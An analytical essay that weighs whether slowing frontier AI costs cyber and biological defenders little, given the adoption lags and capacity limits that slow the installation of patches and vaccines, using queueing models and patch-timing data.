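# Do adoption bottlenecks limit what faster AI progress gives defenders?

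## The argument and its premises

Defences against disease and attack often exist for years before most of the people at risk have them. Smallpox vaccine is an extreme case. The English physician Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that cowpox, a mild infection, protected a boy against smallpox, and within a few years doctors across Europe were vaccinating. Yet in 1967, when the World Health Organization began its intensified campaign against smallpox, an estimated ten million people or more were still catching it each year. For most of the time between Jenner's experiment and the last natural case in 1977, the vaccine worked but nobody brought it to many of the people who needed it. Invention did help towards the end. Freeze-dried vaccine kept its strength in tropical heat, and a forked needle let each vial vaccinate about four times as many people.

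The adoption lag of a defence is the time between its becoming available and its being in use by a given share of those who need it. Such lags now matter to a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems find flaws in software in large numbers, and their developers expect them to speed up work on vaccines and drugs. Some people nonetheless want to slow the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. An obvious objection is that defenders against cyberattack, natural or engineered disease and misbehaving AI would have to wait for better tools. One reply is that better tools are not what these defenders lack. As an argument it has four premises:

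1. A defence prevents harm only where it is in place.
2. Downstream stages (approving, buying, installing and maintaining a defence) now limit how much is in place. The upstream stages, finding or inventing the defence, do not.
3. More capable AI would relax the downstream stages little.
4. A delay would not leave attackers relatively better off.

Therefore delaying frontier AI costs defenders little.

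The harm a defence prevents, its defensive payoff, depends on how well it works, how many of those exposed have it in place, and when they get it. Premise 1 follows from this and few people would dispute it, though the work of putting a defence in place varies greatly. A webmail company that repairs its own servers gives every customer the repair at once, but to fix a flaw in a hospital scanner, somebody has to deal with each hospital and perhaps each scanner.

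Premise 2 is about the present and premise 3 is about the future, so someone can accept premise 2 and reject premise 3. An overworked IT department may be the bottleneck in a hospital's security today, but next year's AI may do much of that department's work. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security writer Bruce Schneier expects AI to automate writing fixes as well as finding flaws. He thinks finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers can never use a flaw again once a defender has fixed it.

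Premise 4 compares how well defenders and attackers would use the extra months. If attackers used them better, the conclusion could fail even if the first three premises were true. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes a dynamic that makes this comparison hard to judge. The best model costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast. Cheap models can later do what only a frontier model can do today, and they include open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon have and can prepare for it. A delay that held back the frontier and the models that catch up with it equally would leave the buffer the same length. If it held back only the frontier, the buffer would shrink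 for every ability that no model has yet reached.

### The path of a software fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for instance to read data or take over a machine. Defence starts when a researcher, the vendor's own staff or, increasingly, an AI system finds the flaw. A well-meaning finder reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor's programmers then reproduce the flaw, write a patch (a change to the software that removes the vulnerability) and check that it breaks nothing else before the vendor releases the patch. At about this time, the flaw usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, the public entry that gives a disclosed vulnerability its standard identifier.

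Attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability before it becomes public or before a patch exists, in which case it is called a zero-day. Releasing a patch also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what changed, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

The work then passes to the organisations that run the software. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists the steps a defender may take in response to a critical threat: evaluation, triage, integration, testing, change control, deployment and validation. Triage means deciding which items to handle first. Defenders can use the KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) catalogue for this, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Change control is the formal sign-off that many organisations require before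 anyone alters a running system, and it is the closest equivalent in software to a regulator's approval. Defenders often don't need to buy anything, because vendors generally give patches to customers whose version they still support. An organisation on an older version may have to buy a new licence or a new machine before it can install a patch.

After installing a patch, staff have to confirm that it took effect, keep a list of what software runs where, and make sure that nobody restores an old copy of the system that still has the flaw. This upkeep never ends, because new patches arrive every month.

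According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a team with modern cloud systems and good automation may patch in hours, while a team that installs an old application by hand may need months. A factory may be unable to patch at all without stopping production. So premise 2 could be true of the factory but false of the cloud team.

The premise is close to conventional wisdom in the security industry. An opinion article, Federal News Network's *AI is about to overwhelm cyber defenses for one simple reason* (2026), argues that remediation, not discovery, holds security teams back in most organisations, and that those teams already face more CVEs than they can rank and address. In support, it cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that the exploitation of known vulnerabilities is among the most common ways into a victim's systems. That fits premise 2, although a known vulnerability does not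 always have a patch. The volume of fixes is rising. In July 2026 Microsoft released patches for more than 600 vulnerabilities, a record for one month, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). That figure does not measure how many of the patches defenders install.

Defences against misbehaving AI, such as monitoring programs and tight limits on what an AI agent can access, mostly reach users as software too and go through much the same stages.

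### The path of a vaccine

Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs, tests and protective devices used against an outbreak or a biological attack. For a vaccine, discovery means identifying the pathogen and finding a part of it that the immune system can learn to recognise. Development means testing that candidate in the laboratory and in animals, and separately working out how to make it in quantity to a constant standard. Small early trials in people then test for side effects and a suitable dose, and larger ones measure the immune response. A final trial, usually with thousands of volunteers, compares how many fall ill with and without the vaccine. Its length depends partly on how often the volunteers are exposed to the disease, which a better tool for designing vaccines does not change.

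A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the trial data and the manufacturing. Some diseases, such as anthrax and smallpox, are too rare and too deadly for a trial of whether the vaccine protects people. For these, the FDA can accept evidence of protection from animals along with evidence of safety in humans. After approval, somebody has to buy the vaccine. When it is meant for an attack that has not happened, the only large buyer is often a government, which must pay years ahead for something it hopes never to use. Installing a vaccine means filling vials, shipping them cold, finding staff, and persuading people to turn up, often twice. Upkeep means giving boosters, making new versions when the pathogen changes, and replacing expired stock.

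Patches and vaccines go through the same stages, but the work falls in different places. Copying a patch costs almost nothing, while every dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured. But a regulator approves a vaccine once for a whole country, whereas thousands of organisations each decide for themselves whether a patch is safe to install. To speed up the downstream stages, AI would have to do different jobs in the two cases.

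### What "delaying frontier AI" means

In this argument, a delay means that new models arrive later than they otherwise would, while existing models stay in use. Defenders keep their current tools and can continue learning to use them, but they wait longer for the next improvement.

This is close to what people in the 2026 debate call pacing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, from the same group, the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a slowdown that could leave existing models with more computing power than before. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on research into new capabilities from 64% to 19% and raises the share spent on serving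 customers from 19% to 51%. They give what they call a rough estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year.

A company can also finish a model on schedule but wait longer to release it to the public. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats this as a separate policy because it does not slow the growth of capabilities. During the wait, the company can give early access to selected defenders, such as hospitals or software vendors, which it could not do if it had delayed training the model instead.

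Proposals to slow AI progress became mainstream during 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, and listed developing security measures as one use for the time. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of those companies, supported slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He ruled out a halt to training and hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. By November he had outlined legislation, and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy analyst Anton Leicht saw a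 "fragile consensus" for pacing in Washington and San Francisco, but very little agreement on what it would involve. What defenders would lose in a slowdown is therefore a current policy question. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI.

### Speed limits between invention and use

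Premises 2 and 3 draw on a more general idea from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises, sometimes with changes to norms, laws and the structure of firms. They find speed limits at every stage and expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades.

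The cases come from several of these stages. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars learned in a similar loop, but because errors on a road can kill, each round could go only a little further than the last, and the process took more than two decades. In medicine, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Outside safety-critical work, an August 2024 survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, yet that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power did little for factory productivity until almost 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, when owners had learned to lay out whole factories around production lines. The survey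 is too old to show how much people use AI now, but the argument concerns the gap it found between having a tool and working with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that adoption "is about software use, not availability", which directly supports premise 1. By the same distinction, a patch that sits uninstalled on a server is available but has not been adopted.

Premise 4 gets none. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay by the same two authors, explains that their argument from slow diffusion concerns the labour market. In their view, misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Narayanan was less careful in an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, where he spoke of bottlenecks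 before AI's effects "both good and bad". But he added that they apply especially to anyone who wants to integrate AI into the economy and get something useful out of it, which is not an attacker's aim.

They don't accept the conclusion either. In their 2025 essay, they warn that restricting AI development could backfire, because defenders need powerful AI to counter attackers who will build their own.

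Their position partly supports premise 3. They hold that the argument for slow effects would apply even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. If so, whether a model arrives a year earlier or later should matter little to defences that have to wait for people and institutions. This conclusion assumes that those human limits stay roughly where they are as AI improves. The latest version of the claim, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), is that human and organisational change will constrain the pace of transformation "more than progress in capabilities". On that wording, capabilities still have some effect on the pace.

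Premise 2 rests mostly on analogy. Narayanan and Kapoor studied how slowly people take up AI, but many defences that AI helps to produce are not AI products. A hospital that installs a patch for a flaw found by a language model does not have to trust the model, retrain its nurses or reorganise its wards. The hospital might install the patch faster than it would adopt any AI tool, or it might take just as long because it has to wait for a quiet weekend. Narayanan and Kapoor's cases also measure how long a stage takes, and a stage can take a long time without limiting how much gets through it.

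## Why a long lag is not the same as a bottleneck

A letter sent by ship may take six weeks to cross an ocean, however many other letters are on board. If the sender posts it a week late, it arrives a week late. Suppose instead that a customs clerk at the port can inspect 100 letters a day and already has 4,000 waiting. If everybody stopped posting letters for a week, the clerk would still inspect the usual 700 that week.

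Timing the letters would show only that both services are slow, not that the clerk is a bottleneck and the other service has none. A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the stage whose improvement would raise the final output, while improving other stages would not. Much of the evidence for premise 2 consists of long adoption lags, so it matters which kind of slowness caused them. A delay to frontier AI can do little harm in either case, but the conditions differ.

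### When adoption simply takes time

The adoption curve, A(t), is the share of those exposed who have a defence t years after it becomes available. In a pure lag, each adopter needs a certain time to act, and that time does not depend on how many other defences are on the way. If the invention comes D years late, the curve plotted by calendar date moves D years to the right and keeps its shape.

The cost depends on a horizon H, the date up to which the protection matters. It might be the date when the danger ends, or when something better replaces the defence. Measure H from the day when the defence would have arrived without a delay. Total protection up to H is then the area under the curve from 0 to H. With the delay, adopters get only as far along the curve as H − D, and the loss is the difference:

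protection lost = ∫ A(t) dt, from t = H − D to t = H

A delay of D years therefore removes the last D years of the adoption curve, when many more people would have had the defence than in the first D years.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let adoption rise in a straight line from nobody to everybody over ten years and then stay complete. A full-adoption year is the protection that comes from everyone having the defence for one year. A one-year delay has these effects:

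| Horizon (years) | Protection without delay | Protection with delay | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 4.05 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 15.00 | 14.00 | 1.00 |

The loss reaches a quarter of a full-adoption year by year 3 and a whole one by year 11, after which it stops growing. If everyone had adopted the defence on the day it came out, a one-year delay would also have caused a loss of exactly one full-adoption year, all of it in the first year. Slow adoption therefore postpones the loss but doesn't reduce it over a long enough horizon.

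Over three years, the delay removes 0.25, which is small compared with a full year of protection but more than half of the 0.45 the defence would have given by then without the delay. Someone who expects the danger to be over in three years has little reason to fear the delay, but also little reason to expect much from the invention.

The table suits a steady danger, such as ordinary crime. For a single attack, only the number of people protected on that day matters. In the same example, the delay leaves 10 percentage points fewer people protected on any date between year 1 and year 10, so if an epidemic struck in year 5, 40% would be protected instead of 50%. With instant adoption, the delay would leave 100 points fewer people protected in the first year and make no difference afterwards. Slow adoption makes the delay's worst possible effect much smaller, but the delay can do damage over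 a longer period. If an attack is equally likely at any time in the next few decades, the average loss from the delay is the same whether adoption is slow or instant.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies the same mathematics to a curve showing the value of humanity's situation over time. He finds that shifting such a curve by a short time changes the total by roughly the length of the shift multiplied by the difference between the curve's final and starting heights. The shape in between hardly matters. An adoption curve starts at zero, so a short delay D reduces the total by about D × A(H), which is small when few people would have had the defence by the horizon.

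Ord's result also depends on what sets the end date, a point he develops in a shorter essay, Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Something independent of progress may fix the date, or the date may move with progress. For defences, the equivalent question is whether a delay to frontier AI would also put off the danger. If both moved by a year, people would have as long to adopt the defence as before, and the delay would not reduce protection. That could be true of misbehaving AI, but delaying AI would not put off natural disease.

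This assumes that the curve keeps its shape. A health service that used the extra year to train vaccinators would have a steeper curve and lose less. But if a hospital replaces its scanners every ten years and orders new ones just before the late defence comes out, the one-year delay might set it back ten years.

### When a stage can handle only so much

A capacity limit is the most items that a stage can process in a given time. A backlog is the set of items waiting at a stage because its capacity is full. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) models the number of known, unfixed vulnerabilities in an organisation as the previous period's number plus new discoveries minus fixes, with a minimum of zero.

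Suppose a team has a backlog of 4,000 findings, receives 300 more each month and fixes 100. After a year it has made 1,200 fixes, and its backlog has grown to 4,000 + 3,600 − 1,200 = 6,400. If new findings had stopped for that year, the team would still have made 1,200 fixes, and its backlog would have shrunk to 2,800. The original backlog was enough for 40 months of work, so only a longer stop would leave the team idle. If the team had started with a backlog of 400 and received no new findings, it would have run out of work after four months and made 800 fewer fixes that year.

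A complete stop is an extreme case, because existing models would keep finding flaws during a delay to frontier AI. The flow might stay at 300 a month instead of rising to 600, but this team would make 1,200 fixes in either case.

The smaller backlog doesn't mean the software is safer, though, because the 3,600 unreported flaws are still in the programs and an attacker may find them.

The figure of 100 fixes a month can also change. Etcibasi and colleagues separate the number of people working on fixes from the team's total output, which gives an output per person. They fitted both to open-source bug reports and to several years of security tickets from a logistics company. They report estimating the resources with 91–96% accuracy, but they had to let the values change from one period to the next. Better tools can raise output per person without adding staff, and Premise 3 is in effect the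 claim that AI will not raise it much.

### Serious findings jump the queue

So far every fix has counted equally. Now suppose that five of the 300 monthly findings are serious, and that fixing one of these prevents as much harm as 100 ordinary fixes. The team always takes serious findings first, so none remain in its backlog. In a normal year it fixes 60 serious flaws and 1,140 ordinary ones, which together prevent as much harm as 7,140 ordinary fixes. In a year without new findings it still makes 1,200 fixes, but all are ordinary, so it prevents 83% less harm. These numbers are again invented, but in general a capacity limit keeps the harm from delay small only if the new findings would have been no more valuable than those the team would otherwise work on.

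Teams differ in how much they prioritize serious issues. In *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, Stucke (2026) tested whether an issue's severity label predicts how fast programmers resolve it. A score of 0.5 means the label predicts no better than chance, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The Apache Software Foundation's volunteer projects scored 0.505. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, scored 0.643, and security fixes at the software company Red Hat scored 0.785. The three organizations differ in many other ways, so the scores don't prove that stricter management caused the difference.

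Stucke then replayed the Apache and Mozilla records, keeping capacity the same but handling the most serious items first. Critical items spent 227 fewer days in the queue at Apache and 59 fewer at Mozilla, assuming effort can move freely between items with the same owner. An organisation that prioritises its work well would therefore lose more from a pause in discoveries than one that does not, because it would have acted on the most important new findings.

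Waits can also be long at a stage that still has spare capacity. In a model of the Apache queue, Stucke reserved part of the capacity for critical items. With 19.7% reserved, the reserved part was busy 90% of the time and critical items took 640 days on average, compared with the 265 days observed. With 25.4% reserved, it was busy 70% of the time and the average fell to 137.5 days. Nobody has tried this reservation in practice, but such steep changes are typical of queues that run close to capacity.

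### Speeding up one stage of several

Suppose a fix takes 12 months from the first search for a flaw to installation, and the search takes two of them. If an AI system finds the flaw instantly, the process still takes ten months, so it is only 12/10 = 1.2 times as fast. Halving the other ten months instead would make it 12/7, or about 1.7, times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl first applied to computer processors. If a stage takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For the search, p is one sixth, so even an infinite s gives only 1.2.

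The law limits how much time faster discovery can save, because no stage can save more time than it takes, but it doesn't limit how much delay a late start can cause. If the search starts 12 months late, the fix arrives in month 24 instead of month 12, because the work after discovery still takes ten months. The law also covers only the time for one item, so an AI system that found six times as many flaws could lead to six times as many fixes if the later stages had the capacity.

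*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a more realistic calculation for patches. Its model starts on the day a vulnerability becomes public. Defenders have to write and install a patch, while attackers write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. A computer is exposed if an exploit exists and the computer lacks the patch. About 80% of vulnerabilities have a patch on the day of disclosure, and the model covers the rest.

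The technical companion, Lohn and Jackson's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), uses delays from earlier studies. Once a patch is available, the share of computers that have it after t days is 1 − e^(−t/144), so half have it after about 100 days. An unpatched computer's chance of getting the patch tomorrow doesn't depend on how many other patches are pending, so the model has a lag but no queue. About half of vulnerabilities have an exploit within 50 days. Lohn and Jackson also assume that exploits spread instantly once they exist, and that flaws that are quicker to exploit are not quicker to patch. With these inputs, the share of computers exposed peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

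Lohn and Jackson then changed one stage at a time. Removing the whole delay in writing patches lowered the peak by about 13%, less than the 25% or so gained by installing patches five times as fast. This is good support for premise 2, at least for this one upstream stage. The model also gives some support to premise 4. If patches and exploits could both be ready instantly, but people installed patches as slowly as before, 30% more computers would be exposed on day 100 than with neither advance. Holding back both technologies would therefore help defenders against the software flaws the model covers.

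The delay in writing exploits is the model's weakest input today. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 finding that writing an exploit for a vulnerability took about three weeks on average, and warns that AI could relieve the shortage of people skilled enough to do it. If so, the version with instant exploits is closer to the present. The model also leaves out flaws that attackers find and keep to themselves, which faster installation can't fix until a defender finds them too.

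### A model of too many findings

In Lohn and Jackson's model, defenders install each patch at the same pace however many arrive. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) assumes instead that fixing capacity is limited. Faghani's model represents an organisation as a network of systems. Each system has a pool of undiscovered flaws, a backlog of known ones and a maximum rate of fixing, and AI multiplies the speed of discovery by a factor k. Only actionable findings, meaning those that are real and worth fixing, join the backlog.

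The backlog grows without limit unless, averaged over the long run, actionable findings arrive more slowly than the organisation can fix them. Over a short period, the critical value of k is the fixing capacity divided by the number of actionable findings that would arrive without AI. For example, a hypothetical team that can fix 100 flaws a month and would receive 50 without AI can cope with anything less than a doubling of discovery.

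In the long run k matters less, because once the existing flaws have been found, nobody can find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Faghani therefore distinguishes a temporary shock, while AI finds the flaws left from past years, from a lasting flow that depends on new code. A delay might reduce the number of fixes only slightly during the shock, when there is a backlog to work through, and much more once fixing has caught up.

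Nobody knows how long such a shock would last. Lohn and Jackson also modelled discovery and found that simple automated testing runs out of new flaws within months. In their model, participants in bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, slow down so gradually that they are still finding flaws after ten years. An AI system that searched as inventively as these participants could keep a backlog growing for a long time.

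Faghani's account of triage counts against the queue-jumping example. When findings arrive faster than staff can assess them, staff sort them less well, and serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. A pause in new findings could then bring the most important fixes sooner.

In simulations of 260 systems over 70 time steps, with discovery at one to ten times its normal speed, both the backlog and the extent of compromise rose as discovery sped up. Faghani also compared two remedies at eight times the normal speed, in a network dominated by a few hubs. Doubling the fixing capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, segmentation (weakening the connections between systems by 60%) gave 0.83, and both together gave 0.62. These scores are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that segmentation can work better than faster fixing in such networks.

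A more serious problem with using the model to judge a delay is that it counts only known flaws as adding to the danger, so an attacker can never use a flaw that the defenders have not found. Part of the rise in risk with faster discovery comes from that assumption. All the inputs are also synthetic, and the simulation can't show whether any real organisation has passed its critical k.

### Telling a lag from a capacity limit

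A stage can have many open items without being at capacity. By Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average number of open items equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each stays open. If 300 patches arrive every month and each takes ten months to install for reasons unrelated to how many others are open, 3,000 will be open at any time, even though none is waiting for capacity. A capacity limit shows up as longer waits per item when more items arrive.

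*Prioritization to Prediction, Vol 3*, by the security research company Cyentia, reports that organisations of every size closed about one in ten of their open vulnerabilities in a month. GRC Outlook gives about 15% from a later volume of the series. The pattern comes from comparing different organisations, so it doesn't establish that any one of them has a lag rather than a bottleneck. Those with more vulnerabilities probably have more staff too, and each could still have a fixed capacity. If a single organisation did keep closing one in ten as its findings rose, it would fix more simply because it had more to fix. The invented team with 4,000 findings would then close about 4,320 in a year with 300 arriving each month, and about 2,870 with none arriving, so a halt in new findings would reduce its fixes by some 1,450 instead of leaving them unchanged.

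Stucke's records are closer to what is needed because they follow the same queues over time. About 94% of Apache issues, and nearly all of Mozilla's, arrived in queues where work came in at least as fast as programmers finished it. Issues in those queues took about three times as long to resolve as those in shrinking queues. In two Apache projects that went from overloaded to shrinking, the median time for critical items fell, from 47 days to 15 in one and from 277 days to 71 in the other. Two projects can't establish a cause, but times would also fall this way if capacity had been the limit.

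These records mostly cover programmers resolving general software issues, not hospitals or factories installing the resulting fixes. They suggest a limit before the patch is released, earlier than in premise 2. There are similar signs for vulnerabilities in particular. According to *the receipts are in*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the US standards agency NIST marked about 29,000 waiting CVE records as "Not Scheduled", and some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

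One defence can meet both kinds of limit on its way to users. A vaccine trial is mostly a lag, since a second vaccine can go through its own trial at the same time, whereas a factory can fill only so many vials a week. For each stage of a defence, then, the cost of delay depends on three questions:

1. Is the limit a lag or a capacity? If twice as many items arrived, would each take as long as before, or would the wait grow? With a lag, a later invention means later protection, however slow the stage is.
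2. Is there a backlog? If so, it has to last as long as the delay, and the items in it have to be worth as much as the new ones that the delay holds back. Otherwise the delay costs protection even at a full stage.
3. Over what horizon does the danger run? With a lag, a delay costs little if few people would have had the defence before the danger passed. It also costs little if the danger itself would come later by the same amount.

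## How long organisations take to install patches

Once a vendor has released a patch, the last step is for owners to install it on their machines. A machine stays vulnerable until its owner does this, so premise 2 should be easiest to confirm at this step.

The broadest measurements are in Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report, the *2026 DBIR* (2026). They cover more than 13,000 organisations, but only the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue, which everybody has a strong reason to patch because attackers have already used them. The data come from programs that scan an organisation's machines for known flaws. Verizon counted a vulnerability as fully remediated when the organisation had patched it on every machine where it appeared.

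Organisations fully remediated 26% of their KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with 38% a year earlier. They patched another 58% on some machines but not all. The share they left untouched rose from 12% to 16%, and the median time to full remediation rose from 32 days to 43.

The median organisation also had more KEV vulnerabilities to patch, with 16 in 2025 compared with 11 in 2024. Verizon takes this as support for its hypothesis that organisations are short of patching capacity. Some of the fall from 38% to 26% could be due to timing, because the count is a snapshot at the end of the year. Organisations had only a few weeks to fully remediate a flaw that a scanner found in December.

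### Nine days or 43

Qualys, a company that sells vulnerability-management software, gave Verizon more than a billion records for a second analysis. Each record tracks an instance, Qualys's term for one vulnerability on one machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days while the number of instances grew by 78%.

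Qualys's figure of nine days and Verizon's figure of 43 days are compatible because Qualys measures the time to patch each machine, whereas Verizon measures the time until an organisation has patched every affected machine. This difference also explains how organisations could fix 91% of instances but fully remediate only 26% of vulnerabilities. If each machine had an independent 91% chance of getting a patch, a vulnerability on 14 machines would have only a 27% chance of being patched on all of them.

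Sistany (2026) points out in *After Cheap Discovery* that the median describes only the items that somebody closed, so it can stay steady while the share of flaws fixed falls. Suppose a team receives 10 flaws one year and fixes nine of them, each after nine days. The next year it receives 20, fixes 10 after nine days each and leaves the rest unfixed. Its median is still nine days, but the share it fixes has dropped from 90% to 50%.

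The real decline was much smaller than that. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives these figures for four yearly cycles:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |
| Closed (millions) | 61.1 | 115.9 | 285.1 | 480.2 |
| Share closed | 88.9% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Still open 28 days after KEV listing | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
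| Median days from detection to closure | 11 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

The average time to closure fell from 32.0 days in 2024 to 23.6 days in 2025. The average leaves out machines that nobody patches, so the improvement is less encouraging than it looks.

Qualys also measured the first week from two starting points. Seven days after CISA added a vulnerability to the KEV catalogue, 68.1% of instances were still open in 2025, 8.1 percentage points more than in 2024. Seven days after an organisation's own scanner detected an instance, 60.2% were still open, only 1.9 points more than in 2024. Most of the first-week slowdown therefore happened before staff had a detection to act on. Organisations patched 12.1% of instances before the KEV listing in 2025, down from 16.6% in 2024, and their scanners seem to have found more of the remaining ones late.

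### Moody's longer medians

In October 2026, the credit-rating agency Moody's published a more pessimistic estimate, based on February 2026 data from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security largely from what it can observe over the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Moody's put the median time to patch at 87 days for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days for the rest.

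Moody's figure of 87 days is about twice Verizon's 43, even though Verizon applies a stricter test, requiring every machine to be patched. One reason is that Moody's counts from public disclosure and Verizon from detection. If a vendor discloses a flaw on 1 March, a scanner finds it on 10 April and staff finish patching on 23 May, Moody's method gives 83 days and Verizon's gives 43.

The two medians also cover different sets of flaws. Half of the exploited flaws in Moody's analysis were still open after 87 days, so that median includes flaws that are never fixed. Verizon's median can't include them, because only 26% of vulnerabilities were fully remediated and a median across all of them can't be calculated until half are.

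Finally, the samples differ. Moody's looked at flaws disclosed in the previous two years, while Verizon included older ones, and an organisation that runs a vulnerability scanner probably takes more care than one that doesn't. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributes.

Moody's result also shows that organisations give serious flaws only modest priority. On average, they patched exploited flaws 20 days sooner than others, cutting the time by about a fifth.

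### Older records and silent updates

Slow installation is an old problem. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) tracked patches for ten popular desktop programs on 8.4 million computers over five years. By the time an exploit for a flaw appeared, the median share of vulnerable computers with the patch was at most 14%. *Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias et al., 2019) studied 28,000 enterprises and found that patching 90% of vulnerable desktop machines took more than six months on average, and servers took longer. Both studies are too old to describe current practice, but their times are similar to those Moody's reports, as is the 100-day half-life in Lohn and Jackson's model.

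Nappa and colleagues also found that programs with an automatic updater got their patches sooner. An earlier paper co-written by a Google employee, *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009), used Google's web server logs to measure how much the type of updater matters. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome users had the new version, which Chrome installed without asking. Firefox, which downloaded the update but asked the user before installing it, reached 85%. Apple's Safari reached 53%. Opera, whose users had to download and install the new version themselves, reached 24%.

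People who chose Opera in 2009 may have differed from people who chose Chrome, so the updater may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still large for products that do the same job, and better discovery of flaws did not cause it. Patching can be slow when a program has no automatic updater. Attackers were already using a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program, when it was disclosed. Organisations in Qualys' records took an average of 137 days after the disclosure to patch it, and about 15% of vulnerable systems still had the flaw after a year.

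### What takes the time

A browser can update itself because little else depends on it. Most of what a company runs is harder to change.

Staff first have to know that they run the vulnerable software, which may be a component that the buyer of a product never sees listed. Spring4Shell was a flaw in one such component. The average instance took 266 days to close, which Qualys calculates as 5.4 times the median, so a minority of instances stayed open for a very long time. Organisations also lose track of some machines altogether. Barracuda's *What companies patch, and what they don’t* (2026) describes a 1999 flaw in the default settings of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, that survives on machines nobody has revisited and where nothing prompts anyone to fix it.

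The people who learn about a flaw often don't run the affected machine. In a survey for Ponemon Institute's *Costs and Consequences of Gaps in Vulnerability Response* (2020), 88% of respondents had to coordinate with other teams to get a patch installed, which added 12 days on average.

Somebody then has to test the patch, because it can break programs that relied on the old behaviour. Sistany lists this risk among the expensive parts of remediation, along with customers' upgrade cycles and backporting, the vendor's work of adapting a fix to older versions. All three are separate from writing the patch. Sistany concedes that this is an argument, and that no published breakdown of costs confirms it.

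Installing a patch often requires a restart, so many organisations save patches for a change window, an agreed period, perhaps one night a month, when staff may interrupt a system. One window can take several patches, but a patch that just misses it has to wait for the next one, even if staff are free. Adding staff would not shorten this lag unless they made interruptions safer or rarer.

Survey answers point to lags and capacity limits about equally. In IBM's *The state of vulnerability management in the cloud and on-premises*, an older survey, 58% of respondents blamed delays on having no tolerance for downtime, and 55% on having too few resources for the volume of patches. The same share, 58%, could not track whether patches were installed on time.

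Some organisations put a lot of labour into managing vulnerabilities. A researcher who presented nine interviews at NIST in 2023 estimated that a European logistics company with tens of thousands of employees spent about 20,000 staff hours a year on it, or roughly ten full-time jobs. A US military organisation with only hundreds of people spent about 15,000 hours, while several software companies of similar size spent 1,000 or fewer. Nine interviews are too few to establish a typical figure, but they show that the hours vary widely.

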